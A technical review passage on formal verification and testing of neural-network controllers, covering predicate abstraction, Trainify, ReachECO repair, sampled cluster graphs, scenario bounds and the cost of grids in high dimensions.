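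The loop begins with no predicates, so all states belong to a single cluster. Such a coarse graph has few edges, but each one is slow to compute because the solver must analyse the network over a large region. Vinzent and Hoffmann report that in the earlier experiments, building the graph was fastest with an intermediate number of predicates. To limit the work, they first examine the clusters that differ from the unsafe condition in the fewest predicates, and stop as soon as they find a failure path. They build the full reachable graph only in the last round, if the controller is safe.

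Their path test avoids giving the solver several copies of the network. It first leaves out the network and checks whether the path's sequence of actions can take any start state to an unsafe state. If it can't, the weakest preconditions along the path become new predicates. In the worked example, the sequence is the single action +2, which takes the start states only as far as 6.5, so this step would add the predicate x ≥ 6.

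If the solver finds a suitable run, the verifier evaluates the network at each state along it. If the network selects the required action every time, the run is a counterexample. Otherwise, the network selects a different action at some state on the run, even though it selects the required one at the witness in the same cluster. Suppose the run arrives at a speed of 3 and the witness has a speed of 7. One refinement, called witness splitting, adds the predicate "speed ≥ 7" and a similar predicate for every other variable in which the two states differ. The alternative separates the state on the run from the rest of the cluster with "speed ≤ 2", "speed ≥ 4" and similar predicates for the other variables. In both cases, the verifier also carries the new predicates back along the path as weakest preconditions.

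Since this test follows only one run, it may reject a path that a run from another start state could complete. This does not make the final verdict wrong, because the refinement keeps the graph conservative and the search can find the path again. Vinzent and Hoffmann prove that the loop ends after finitely many rounds. The proof requires a finite number of states, so it does not apply to a continuous system such as cart-pole.

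The tests covered 27 combinations of a planning problem and a network with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 nodes each. The problems involved stacking blocks, sliding tiles and delivering packages by truck. With a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, witness splitting solved 20 cases, proving 14 controllers safe and 6 unsafe. Excluding single states solved 17 cases but was faster more often. Without the rule for which clusters to examine first, witness splitting failed on 7 of the 20 cases it had solved.

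Verifying a small network that stacked four blocks took 10 rounds and 8.6 seconds, and required 10% of all possible threshold predicates. Verifying the largest network for a sliding-tile puzzle took 66 rounds and almost 12 hours, and required 93% of them. The clusters for the puzzle distinguished nearly every value of every variable, so grouping the states saved little.

A comparison method that checked runs of increasing length found five of the six unsafe controllers but proved none safe. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) also compared policy predicate abstraction with the general-purpose model checker nuXmv. Again, only policy predicate abstraction proved any controllers safe.

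Witness splitting adds predicates for all the variables that differ between the two states, although only some may affect the network's choice. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to identify the relevant ones. Starting from the witness, they moved the variables towards their values in the other state and used a solver to find which could change without affecting the action. They then split only on the remaining variables.

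They ran seven versions of the method ten times each on 18 cases, and at least one version solved 16 of them. Selecting variables this way was fastest in 7 cases, and using all the variables was fastest in 5. Choosing variables and cuts at random took about as long as the best version in more than half of the solved cases. Cutting at the witness generally worked better than cutting halfway between the two states. Running times varied so much between repetitions that these results give little reason to prefer one version, and the benchmarks may have been too small to show a difference.

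Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) extend the method to probabilistic systems in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*.

### Trainify

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) changes the controller as well as the clusters. It first trains a network on coarse grid boxes, with one action for each box. It then builds the graph and checks the required properties. If a property fails, it splits the boxes where the violation occurs, resumes training on the finer boxes, and checks again.

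Trainify halves a box only along the variables that appear in the property. Suppose the property says that the car in Mountain Car eventually reaches the hilltop, and the property fails in the box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02. The property mentions only position, so the new boxes have positions from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2, with the same speeds as before. This keeps the number of boxes down. But if the car needs different actions at different speeds within that range, splitting by position may not help.

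Trainify does not check whether a failure path is real. Jin and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the exact initial state within a box is unknown. The path test can start from every initial state in the box, so it does not need the exact one, although overestimates may leave the result undecided. Skipping the test can cause unnecessary splits and training, but it cannot make an unsafe controller pass. Each round of retraining also changes the map F, which can remove the old failure or introduce a new one elsewhere, so Trainify is not guaranteed to finish.

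The edges are another possible weakness. Trainify uses the numerical library SciPy to find the largest and smallest next value of each variable. A numerical optimizer can miss the true maximum, so a strict proof would also need an error bound. An example in the paper also contains an arithmetic error that would omit real moves. For the Mountain Car box above and an action of 0.001, the example gives a maximum next speed of 0.0165, but under the paper's equations, a car at position 0.2 and speed 0.02 would next have a speed of about 0.0189.

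Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six control tasks. For comparison, they also trained ordinary controllers and checked them with the verification tool Verisig 2.0. B1 and B2 are standard nonlinear systems with two variables, and Tora is the cart on springs with a rotating arm. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for a smaller network and the second for a larger one. Trainify's times are averages for a single round of verification, so they do not include training or the time spent on further rounds.

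| Task | Property | Trainify (all proved) | Ordinary controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reaches the hilltop | 26.8 s; 29.1 s | Proved in 45.5 s; 3,709 s |
| Mountain Car | Speed above 0.02 near position 0.2 | 5.9 s; 7.1 s | Property not supported |
| Pendulum | Stays within 90 degrees | 1.2 s | Property not supported |
| Cart-pole | Cart and pole stay within limits for n steps | 3,266 s | Property not supported; 12 violations in simulation |
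| B1 | Reaches the target | 89.0 s; 66 s | Proved in 4.6 s; 28.2 s |
| B1 | Stays in the safe region | 5.3 s; 3.8 s | Proved in 4.6 s; 28.2 s |
| B2 | Reaches the target | 1.2 s; 1.3 s | Undecided; 27 and 23 violations in simulation |
| B2 | Stays in the safe region, at least until it reaches the target | 1.3 s; 1.7 s | Property not supported |
| Tora | Two variables stay within limits for n steps | 1,132 s; 1,242 s | Proved in 1,271 s; 6,829 s |

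Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and property, and Verisig proved 8. This difference is weak evidence of which verifier is stronger. Verisig did not support the property in six of the other eight cases. In the remaining two, simulations showed that the controllers violated the property, so no sound verifier could have proved them safe.

Trainify has a clearer advantage in running time. Enlarging the Mountain Car network from two layers of 16 nodes to two layers of 200 increased Verisig's time about 80-fold but barely changed Trainify's, because Trainify runs the network only once per box. On B1, however, Verisig was faster for the target property with both networks.

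The average rewards were close across ten pairs of controllers. Those from Trainify scored higher in four pairs, the same in four, and lower in the two B2 pairs. Their rewards also fell more slowly when Jin and colleagues added small amounts of noise to the states. A disturbed state often remains in the same box, so the controller still takes the same action.

### Repair with a safety critic

When the path test finds a real counterexample, adding the run to the training data may remove that failure but create others. Repair methods instead try to correct an existing controller while preserving its useful behaviour. Other methods use probabilistic counterexamples to guide a controller that is still learning.

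Boetius and Leue (2024) propose one such method in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*. They define a function c(s) that is non-negative exactly when s is safe. For cart-pole with a limit of 12 degrees, it could be 12 − |θ|. The safety value of a start state is the lowest value of c along its run:

V(s₀) = minₜ c(sₜ)

If the pole's largest lean is 15 degrees, V is −3. To increase V directly, a training algorithm would have to simulate the run and calculate how changing the weights affects every step. This takes a lot of computation, and the gradients can become extremely large because the calculation passes through the controller repeatedly. Boetius and Leue therefore train a second network, the safety critic, to predict V from the start state.

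The critic can also be wrong, so the method repairs both networks in turn. It first adjusts the critic until it predicts a negative value for every known counterexample. It then adjusts the controller to maximize reward while keeping the critic's predictions for those start states at zero or above. It repeats both steps until simulations from those states no longer fail, then searches for new counterexamples.

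The repaired controller is safe if a verifier that can find every kind of failure finds no more counterexamples. But the method may never finish. Training the critic on the new controller can make the critic wrong about the old one, and the controller may then return to its original weights. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this. They describe the method for any type of controller but leave experiments for future work.

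### Repairing individual cells

ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, changes a controller's actions in selected grid cells instead of retraining it. In the worked example with starts up to 6.01, changing the action on [6, 7) from +2 to −1 would be enough to keep every run below 7, because those states would then move to [5, 6).

Changing only the last action before a failure often can't prevent it. A car may already be going too fast to stop, so the repair has to make it brake earlier. ReachECO starts by moving boxes of states forward from the initial set. If the next step from a box might be unsafe, it looks for a different action there. If it finds none, it goes back one box and looks for an action that allows two safe steps, then goes back another and looks for three, and so on. It accepts an action only if every box that might follow has a safe action of its own for the remaining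 steps.

During this search, ReachECO also records losing regions, where no available action can avoid failure. It then treats them as unsafe so it doesn't repeat the same search.

Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs, favouring actions close to the original ones. If no combination works, ReachECO goes further back in time. The repaired controller is:

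π′(s) = π(s) + Σ_q g_q(s) · Δ_q

Here g_q(s) is 1 if s lies in the repaired cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction to the action. The controller does not change outside the repaired cells. The patch works like a runtime shield whose overrides ReachECO computes in advance. After each repair, ReachECO repeats the forward analysis from the earliest affected step.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the stated number of steps, or for all time if the forward analysis finds an invariant. They also prove that the procedure always ends, though possibly with "unknown", because the grid, the list of actions and the number of steps are finite. An exhaustive search always finds a repair if the grid allows one that the verifier can prove safe despite its overestimates, but trying every action is often impractical.

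In the experiments, the controllers were networks that convert exactly into logic circuits, and each patch became a small additional circuit. The first task was to follow a car moving at constant speed without hitting it. The initial set covered about 96% of the relevant states from which a collision was avoidable. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time, taking 19 seconds on average when it was given only the collision states. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

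When ReachECO's input also included the states that made a collision unavoidable, repair took 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the controller. Fine-tuning the same type of controller on counterexamples, with the same information, took 25 seconds and changed about 97%. Another method, STLGym, was given only the collision states and trained ordinary networks for 200,000 more steps, but none of the resulting controllers was safe in every simulation.

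The second task was to dock a spacecraft in two dimensions. ReachECO proved three controllers safe until docking, following the states for more than 850 steps. This took between 15 and 65 minutes. One controller needed no repair, and another needed changes in 5 cells. Before its repair, the third failed from about 24% of the starting states sampled from the initial set. The repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the grid.

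ReachECO requires a controller with one action per cell, so it cannot repair an ordinary network directly. It may also repair spurious failures. It repeats part of the analysis to discard failures caused by merging boxes, but other overestimates remain. A repair can therefore change a controller that was already safe so that the verifier can prove it safe.

In the third task, steering a car around two obstacles, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible one at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and then proved the controller safe. The simulated runs had almost never entered some of the repaired regions, so Kresse and colleagues could not say whether the changes there prevented rare but real failures or only removed spurious ones.

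## Cluster models built from sampled runs, and the failures they miss

Conservative edges and path tests both require the equations of motion. An engineer who has only logs from a real machine, or a simulator whose equations are hidden, can still build a cluster graph from recorded runs. That graph has an edge from one cluster to another only if some recorded run made that move.

### Estimating edges from recorded runs

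The verifier replaces each recorded state with its cluster and counts the moves. If n(C) recorded steps start in cluster C and n(C, D) of them end in cluster D, the estimated probability of the edge is:

P̂(C, D) = n(C, D) / n(C)

Suppose 200 sampled steps start in cluster C, and 150 of them stay there while 50 move to cluster D. The model gives these two edges probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A move that never occurs in the sampled runs gets no edge. Suppose the system's true probability of moving from C to an unsafe cluster is 1% per step. If the steps are independent, the probability that none of the 200 steps makes this move is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With only 20 steps, it is about 82%. Clusters near unsafe states often have few sampled steps, because a good controller rarely enters them.

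A single missing edge can invalidate the proof for conservative edges, so a "safe" verdict on a sampled graph means only that the recorded moves do not connect a start to a failure. Giving every unobserved move a small probability does not solve the problem, because every cluster then has an edge to the unsafe cluster and the calculated risk depends on the probability the engineer chose.

### Paths that join pieces of different runs

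A sampled graph can also contain failure paths that no run follows. In the one-variable system used earlier to illustrate refinement, runs start between 4 and 4.5 and always stay below 6. Suppose the data also include a run from training that started at 6.5 and moved to 8.5, an unsafe state. Both kinds of run visit the cluster [4, 7), so the graph has an edge from the initial cluster to the unsafe one. The resulting failure path joins the beginning of one run to the end of another.

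Repeating a single recorded move can have the same effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (Coppola, Touloujian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a state between 0 and 1 that halves at every step. Cluster A contains the states above 1/4, and cluster B contains the rest. A run from 0.8 moves to 0.4, which is still in A, and then to 0.2, which is in B. No run makes more than one move within A, but the graph has a self-loop on A, so it contains a path that stays there forever.

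Longer memory can remove such paths. Each graph node then represents a sequence of ℓ consecutive clusters, and one node leads to another if the last ℓ − 1 clusters of the first sequence match the first ℓ − 1 of the second. With ℓ = 2, the node AA still leads to itself. With ℓ = 3, the only nodes are AAB, ABB and BBB, and the graph allows exactly the sequences that real runs produce. Longer memory also makes the graph larger, since k clusters can form up to k^ℓ sequences.

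### STARLA

Joined runs can also help a tester find real failures. STARLA, the method in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, groups states whose Q-values fall in the same intervals. It then searches for failing runs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates.

The search starts with runs from random initial states. To combine two runs, STARLA picks a random point in one, finds another run that visits the same cluster, and swaps everything after that point. It also changes individual states slightly, for instance by shifting the pole's angle, and simulates what happens next. Three scores guide the selection:

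- the total reward, because low-reward runs are often closer to failure
- the predicted probability of failure
- the gap between the controller's preferences for its first and second choices of action, because a small change can more easily alter a close decision

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates the probability of failure. Its inputs record which clusters a run visits but not their order.

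STARLA does not simulate the joined runs during the search, so it has to replay the final candidates. If the controller chooses a different action from the one in the candidate, STARLA gives the controller the candidate's state instead of the actual one. If the controller still chooses a different action, STARLA discards the candidate. The stated justification for this substitution is that real sensors are imperfect and that the two states were usually similar. The cosine distance between them was below 0.25 for 94% of the pairs in cart-pole and 99% in Mountain Car.

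Cosine distance is a weak test of similarity because it compares only the directions of two vectors. The distance between a state and the same state with every variable multiplied by ten is zero, and a distance of 0.25 allows an angle of 41 degrees. A failure that depends on a substituted state shows that the controller can fail when a sensor reading is faulty, but it is not a counterexample for a model with perfect measurements.

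The experiments, published in 2023, compared STARLA with random testing on the same number of simulated runs. A cart-pole run failed if the cart rolled more than 2.4 units from the centre, but a fallen pole did not count. A Mountain Car run failed if the car crossed the left edge. The figures for STARLA are averages over 20 searches:

| Task | Simulated runs | Failures with STARLA | Failures with random testing |
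|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, initial runs free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-pole, initial runs counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car, initial runs free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car, initial runs counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA found between 11% and 32% more failures. But these controllers failed often, in about 33% of random cart-pole runs and 13% of random Mountain Car runs, so the results provide little evidence of how well STARLA finds rare failures.

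They do indicate how unreliable joined runs are. The search had selected nearly all the runs in the first and third rows as likely failures, but only 44% of the cart-pole runs and 16% of the Mountain Car runs were failures that the controller could reproduce.

Zolfagharian (2024) acknowledges in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* that no testing method is guaranteed to find every violation. He therefore adds a monitor, SMARLA, which uses Q-values to predict failures while the controller runs.

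### How many safe runs are enough

If a fraction p of the possible starts leads to failure, N independent random starts all miss the failures with probability:

(1 − p)^N

In the earlier example where about 0.5% of the starts fail, this probability falls from 0.61 with 100 uniform samples to 0.007 with 1,000.

An engineer does not know p in advance but can work backwards from a set of safe runs. Suppose all N runs end safely. The largest failure probability that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

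(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N

The first approximation uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate for small p. With 95% confidence, 100 safe runs bound the failure probability by about 3%, and 1,000 safe runs by about 0.3%. Bounding it by one in a million takes about three million safe runs. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true failure probability is above the bound, the chance that all N runs are safe is less than 5%.

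The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent. A thousand steps of one run do not count as a thousand runs.
- The starts and disturbances have the same distribution in the test as in use. A uniform sample of pole angles says little about a machine that usually starts at one extreme.
- The simulator behaves like the real system, and the test recognizes every failure.
- The runs last as long as the period that the bound should cover. A test of 200 steps says nothing about step 201.
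- The engineer fixes the controller and the number of runs before seeing the results. A controller with a failure probability of 3/N has about a 5% chance of passing, so about one in 20 such controllers will pass.

Even when these assumptions hold, the bound does not show which starting states lead to failure. This matters if someone, such as an attacker, can choose the starting state. The rule also needs no clusters, so a sampled graph is worth building only if it provides more information than the rule does.

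### Scenario bounds and a battery charger

A graph built from one set of sampled runs can support bounds for many properties. Coppola and colleagues derive these bounds from scenario theory, which studies how well conclusions from random samples hold for new samples. They record N runs of H steps, cut them into sequences of ℓ consecutive clusters, and connect overlapping sequences by the rule above. If the data contained every sequence the system can produce, the graph would include every real run of H steps.

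With a finite sample, some sequences may be missing. Let s* be the smallest number of recorded runs that together contain all the sequences in the graph. For any chosen β, the theorem states with confidence 1 − β that:

P(a new run is not in the graph) ≤ ε(s*, N, β)

The bound ε gets smaller as N grows and larger as s* grows. If a few runs contain every sequence, the others added nothing new, so the next run probably won't either. If every path in the graph meets a requirement, a new run meets it with probability at least 1 − ε. The theorem holds for any distribution of starts, provided the new run is drawn independently from the same distribution as the recorded runs.

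Coppola and colleagues applied this to a controller that charges a lithium-ion cell. Every 15 seconds, the controller reads the time, charge, voltage, temperature and previous current, then sets a new current. The cell started between 2.8 and 4.0 volts and between 17 and 32 °C, and had to reach 90% charge within 80 minutes without exceeding 4.2 volts or 45 °C. The simulated cells differed in manufacturing quality and had between 85% and 100% of their original capacity.

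Each cluster was defined by the charge, which was divided into 19 intervals and a target region, and by whether the voltage and the temperature were each within their limits. The resulting 80 clusters could form about 260 billion sequences of six, but the 100,000 simulated runs of the final controller contained only 166 of these.

The first controller failed the check. Coppola and colleagues collected the recorded starts whose first six clusters matched a sequence that begins a failing path. Such a start need not lead to failure, because the rest of the path may come from other runs. The collected starts were spread fairly evenly over the initial set, so Coppola and colleagues divided the set into eight rectangles and trained a separate controller for each. The initial voltage and temperature determine which controller charges the cell.

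The new design passed. Thirteen of the 100,000 runs were enough to contain all 166 sequences, which gave an upper bound of 0.000444, with 99.9999% confidence, on the probability that a new charge leaves the graph. Among a million charges with the same distribution of starting conditions, the bound allows an average of up to 444 to leave the graph, though these would not necessarily fail.

A direct test of this one requirement would give a tighter bound. If all 100,000 runs met it, the calculation behind the 3/N rule would give ln(1,000,000)/100,000, or about 0.000138, at the same confidence. The graph's bound is about three times as large, but it covers every property later checked on the graph. Coppola and colleagues used this to conclude that the cell reaches 50% charge within 33.75 minutes and 70% within 49.25 minutes, with the same probability.

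The published method does not fully explain these time limits. Coppola and colleagues made the charge intervals narrow to avoid self-loops. But 33.75 minutes is 135 steps, and the cell passes through only about 11 intervals before reaching 50%, so it must sometimes stay in one interval for more than six consecutive steps. Under the overlap rule, a sequence of six identical clusters leads to itself, so the graph should contain a path that never finishes charging. The paper does not explain how the check excludes this path. The voltage and temperature limits do not have this problem, because a cell that stays in a safe cluster cannot violate them.

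From some starting conditions, the new controller charged the cell up to 20 minutes faster than a standard method, with about the same loss of capacity. These results all come from a simulator, and Coppola and colleagues leave tests on physical batteries for future work. The bound also covers only the 80 minutes simulated. *Abstraction Learning with Guarantees* (Coppola, 2026) reports that similar bounds can extend beyond the length of the recorded runs, but only with some prior knowledge of the system.

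### Variational abstraction

Neural networks can learn the clusters and the transition probabilities together. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022) train an encoder that turns each state into a short string of bits. States with the same string form a cluster, so 13 bits allow at most 8,192 clusters. Other networks reconstruct the state from its string and predict the reward and the next string. The method also trains a simpler controller that chooses its action from the string alone.

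Two errors measure the model's quality. The first is the average difference between real and predicted rewards, and the second is the average difference between the real and predicted distributions of the next string. Together they bound the average difference between the real system's expected discounted reward and the model's. The bound divides the errors by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, so a reward error of 0.001 contributes 0.1 when γ is 0.99. Sampled runs give estimates of both errors with a known confidence.

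The guarantee applies to the simpler controller, not the original network, and is an average over the states that this controller usually visits. A small region of starting states that lead to failure may barely affect that average.

### Searching where the graph has little data

Le and colleagues combine a sampled graph with a search for failures that the graph may miss. They start with a fixed set of recorded transitions and allow a limited number of new simulations. Their method groups the transitions with a decision tree to build a CAPS graph and estimates the graph's edge probabilities from the data. The model checker Storm then tests requirements such as "the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps is at most 0.01".

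A second network, the risk critic, estimates the total future safety cost of taking an action in a state:

Q_risk(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here c is the cost of a safety violation, and γ gives less weight to later costs. If Storm finds no violation, the method searches for one by simulating the controller from states where the critic predicts high risk and the recorded data are sparse. An ensemble of networks estimates how sparse the data are.

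A violation found by Storm proves the controller unsafe only if an actual run from an allowed start reproduces the failure. Le and colleagues claim that the violation alone is proof, but Storm's path may join pieces of different runs, and the edge probabilities are only estimates.

They also state a guarantee for Storm and the search together:

P(an unsafe run exists that neither method finds) ≤ δ

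The proof makes three assumptions. Every unsafe run must either appear in the graph or start in a cluster marked as high-risk. The critic's error must be at most ε_r for every state and action. The ensemble must detect states and actions unlike the recorded ones, with an error probability of at most δ.

These assumptions already include most of what the proof is meant to establish. The first rules out unsafe runs that start in a seemingly safe cluster and are missing from the graph, which are the main danger of a sampled graph. A finite set of runs cannot confirm the second for infinitely many states. The bound also does not depend on the number of simulations. According to the proof, the search will include poorly covered regions, but a few simulated runs from a region can still miss the one that fails.

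### What the search found

In 2025, Le and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on a simulated diabetes patient. In the navigation tasks, the controller had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. In the diabetes task, it chose insulin doses over 24 hours to keep blood glucose between 65 and 105 mg/dL. Each search could simulate 100 runs.

One baseline searched where the recorded data were sparse. The other, DRLFuzz, followed estimated risk without considering how well the data covered a state. Storm found 5 to 11 violations in each task. The combined search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, more than either baseline. DRLFuzz found the most in the insulin task, with 100.

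In the insulin task, the combined search found failures that were less like the recorded data than those DRLFuzz found. Their average distance from the data, adjusted for its spread, was over 49, compared with 5.8 for DRLFuzz. The distance rose to 534 when the search altered states more often. Such failures are useful if the patient can reach those states, but a large distance may also mean that the search started from a state that never occurs in use.

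The combined search found its first violation in a single run in every task, while the search for sparse data needed up to six runs. DRLFuzz needed one or two and was the fastest overall, taking 2.5 seconds in Navigation2. It also found more varied failures in both navigation tasks, with an average distance between failing runs of 11.36 in Navigation2, compared with 5.23 for the combined search. In the basic insulin task, the combined search found more varied failures, with an average distance of 71.54, compared with 34.96 for DRLFuzz.

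These counts depend on the risk critic, because the search records a violation when the critic's estimate passes a threshold. The search may therefore record false alarms where the critic overestimates the risk and miss real failures where the critic underestimates it.

Le and colleagues also replaced CAPS with k-means, using a similar number of clusters. They measured how often the action assigned to a cluster matched the controller's:

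| Task | Matching actions, CAPS | Matching actions, k-means | Violations Storm found with k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 51% | 36% | 0 |
| Navigation2 | 83% | 60% | 2 |
| Insulin dosing | 37% | 25% | 0 |

For the same controllers, changing only the clustering method to k-means would have changed Storm's result to no violations in two of the three tasks. CAPS matched the controller more often, but in the insulin task its graph still assigned the wrong action to most clusters.

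The last experiment added a shield, which switches to a safer controller when the critic's risk estimate is too high. With the shield, the search found 63 violations in the Maze navigation task and 57 in Navigation2, about a third fewer than without it. Storm found none in either task. Le and colleagues conclude that a shield can make an unsafe controller pass the model check by mistake, so they keep the search as a second check. But the shield and the search use the same critic, so both can miss a danger that the critic underestimates.

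## How size and precision depend on dimension

The dimension of a state space is its number of variables. Conservative and sampled graphs both divide that space into clusters, so each extra variable requires either more clusters or coarser ones.

### The arithmetic of a grid

A grid with 100 intervals per variable has 100ⁿ cells in n dimensions. If an engineer instead fixes the number of cells at N and covers a cube of side 1 with equal boxes, each box has side N^(−1/n):

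| Dimensions | Cells with 100 intervals per variable | Side of each box with 10,000 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 0.1 |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 0.46 |

A computer that processes a million cells per second would take 0.01 seconds for the two-dimensional grid, 100 seconds for the four-dimensional one, and about 32 billion years for the twelve-dimensional one. Storing one byte per cell of the twelve-dimensional grid would require a trillion terabytes.

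If the number of boxes stays at 10,000, each of the twelve variables has only about two intervals. If one variable were the angle of a pole between −12 and 12 degrees, a single box would cover about 11 degrees. Halving the side of every box would take 2¹², or 4,096, times as many boxes.

The number of edges per cell also grows with dimension. If a cell's box of next states crosses one grid line in each variable, the cell has 16 edges in four dimensions and 4,096 in twelve.

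In high dimensions, most cells also lie at the edge of the grid. With k intervals per variable, the share of cells that touch the edge is:

1 − ((k − 2)/k)ⁿ

With k = 10 intervals per dimension, 36% of the grid's cells lie on its boundary in two dimensions, 59% in four and 93% in twelve. If leaving the grid counts as failure, an overestimate of one cell width can create a spurious failure path from any of these boundary cells.

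### How overestimates accumulate

One of the test systems of Peper and colleagues has two variables and a resting point at (5, 5). If a and b are the distances from that point along each axis, then:

a′ = 0.8a − 0.3b, b′ = 0.3a + 0.8b

Each step rotates the state around the resting point and multiplies its distance from that point by about 0.85. But the smallest upright box around the image of a square is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 times as wide as the square. If a verifier draws a new box around the image of the previous one at every step, the box is 2.6 times its original width after ten steps, while the real set of states has shrunk to about a fifth of its size.

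A cluster graph reduces this problem by covering the next states with many small cells instead of one growing box. It still adds an error at each step, because it includes the whole of any cell that the next states touch. For a system with one variable, let h be the cell width and L the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Let eₖ be how far the clusters reachable after k steps extend beyond the states that the system can really reach. Even if the verifier computes each step exactly, the only general guarantee is:

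e₀ ≤ h, and eₖ₊₁ ≤ L · eₖ + h

Suppose a run starts in the middle of a safe range of width 1, so failure is 0.5 away. With cells 0.01 wide, the bound on the error depends on L:

- With L = 0.5, it never exceeds 0.02, because each step shrinks the earlier errors.
- With L = 1, it grows by 0.01 per step and reaches 0.5 after 49 steps.
- With L = 1.2, it passes 0.5 after 13 steps.

With cells 0.46 wide and L = 1, the bound exceeds 0.5 after a single step. Once the accumulated error is as large as the distance to the unsafe set, the graph can contain a failure path from every cluster, even if the real system never fails. A controller that strongly pulls the system back towards a resting point is therefore easier to verify than one that only keeps it from drifting.

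### Loops that the system does not have

Large cells also create loops. A variable that moves by 0.01 per step crosses a cell of width 0.01 in one step but takes about 46 steps to cross one of width 0.46. The larger cell therefore needs a self-loop, so the graph also allows the system to stay in that cell forever.

In Peper and colleagues' Mountain Car test, the share of cells with such a self-loop fell from 65.7% on a 20 × 20 grid to 3.7% on a 100 × 100 grid. Loops can also pass through several cells. If overestimated edges connect two neighbouring cells in both directions, the graph contains a path that alternates between them forever, even if every real run crosses only once. Proving that runs leave each cell within a fixed time removes the self-loops but not these longer loops.

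Even a few self-loops can block many proofs that a system reaches its target. In the test with the three-variable vehicle that steers around an obstacle, only about 0.5% of the clusters built with polyhedra had self-loops, but removing them raised the share of good clusters verified from 19.5% to 40.1%. Many paths to the target apparently passed through those clusters. With boxes, removing all the self-loops raised the share only from 19.2% to 19.6%, so other spurious paths must have blocked most of the proofs.

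Although the guide describes the grids as identical, the starting shares here are slightly lower than the 22.0% and 21.7% it reports elsewhere, and the build times are several times longer. The gains are therefore best interpreted within each experiment.

### What longer build times achieve

Extra computation improved the results in these tests, but sometimes only slightly. For the linear system above, with 10,000 clusters, replacing boxes with polyhedra increased the build time from 0.14 to 1.0 seconds and the verified share from 93.1% to 94.1%. This gain is closer to the small one for the vehicle than to the larger one for Mountain Car.

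Sampled transitions gave the highest share in all three tests: 94.2% for the linear system, 90.0% for Mountain Car and 27.1% for the vehicle. They also took less time to build than polyhedra, but the graph may be missing some real edges.

Peper and colleagues kept sampling until they had 99% confidence that a state drawn uniformly at random has less than a 1% chance of making a transition missing from the graph. This took about 1.4 million samples for Mountain Car and 19.3 million for the vehicle.

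They also interpret the bound as a guarantee that the graph contains every transition with a probability of at least 1% under uniform sampling. But each of the 10,000 Mountain Car clusters contains only 0.01% of the state space, so no single transition can be that likely. Guaranteeing even one particular transition would require a bound of 0.0001 or lower. At 99% confidence, their formula requires at least about 119/β² samples for a bound of β, which is 12 billion for β = 0.0001. The required number of samples grows with the square of the number of clusters, so a grid with 10⁸ cells would need about 10¹⁸.

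### A building with seven variables

The annual ARCH competition compares verification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a building-automation problem with seven variables and random disturbances. The goal is to keep the temperature in one zone within 0.5 °C of 20 °C for six time steps.

In this problem, a tool called IntervalMDP.jl computes the controller by choosing among eight input values to maximize a lower bound on the probability of success. There is no neural network, and the equations of motion are linear apart from constant terms, so neither a neural controller nor strongly nonlinear dynamics can explain the result.

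The grid had 10 intervals for the first variable, 15 for the second and 8 for each of the others, or 4,915,200 cells in total. On a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory, the tool built the finite model in 6.32 seconds. Computing the controller and the lower bound then took 6,396 seconds, and computing the upper bound took another 1,533.

The lower bound on the probability of success was below 10⁻¹⁰ for every cell. Averaged over six steps, the guaranteed chance of staying safe was less than about 2.2% per step. The upper and lower bounds differed by more than 99.99 percentage points, so the controller could almost always succeed or almost always fail.

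Abate and colleagues do not explain this gap. The grid's shape probably contributed, since about 84% of its cells touch the edge in at least one variable. A sound lower bound has to count leaving the grid as failure, even when the relevant temperature is still within its limits.

They also warn that implementations use different equations for this building, varying in whether the dynamics are linear or affine and whether they include control. They therefore print the equations they used. These differences make comparisons between tools less reliable, but they do not explain why the bounds for these equations are so far apart.

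The same tool also gave imprecise results in lower dimensions:

| System | Variables | Cells | Mean lower bound | Mean gap between bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot, reaching a target | 2 | 441 | 99.99% | 0.007 points |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2,500 | 29.19% | 63.70 points |
| Automated anaesthesia | 3 | 4,800 | 34.31% | 65.69 points |
| Building, smaller version | 4 | 1,225 | 6.20% | 24.67 points |

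The tasks and time limits differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of dimension. The two systems with two variables show how much precision can vary even when the dimension is the same.

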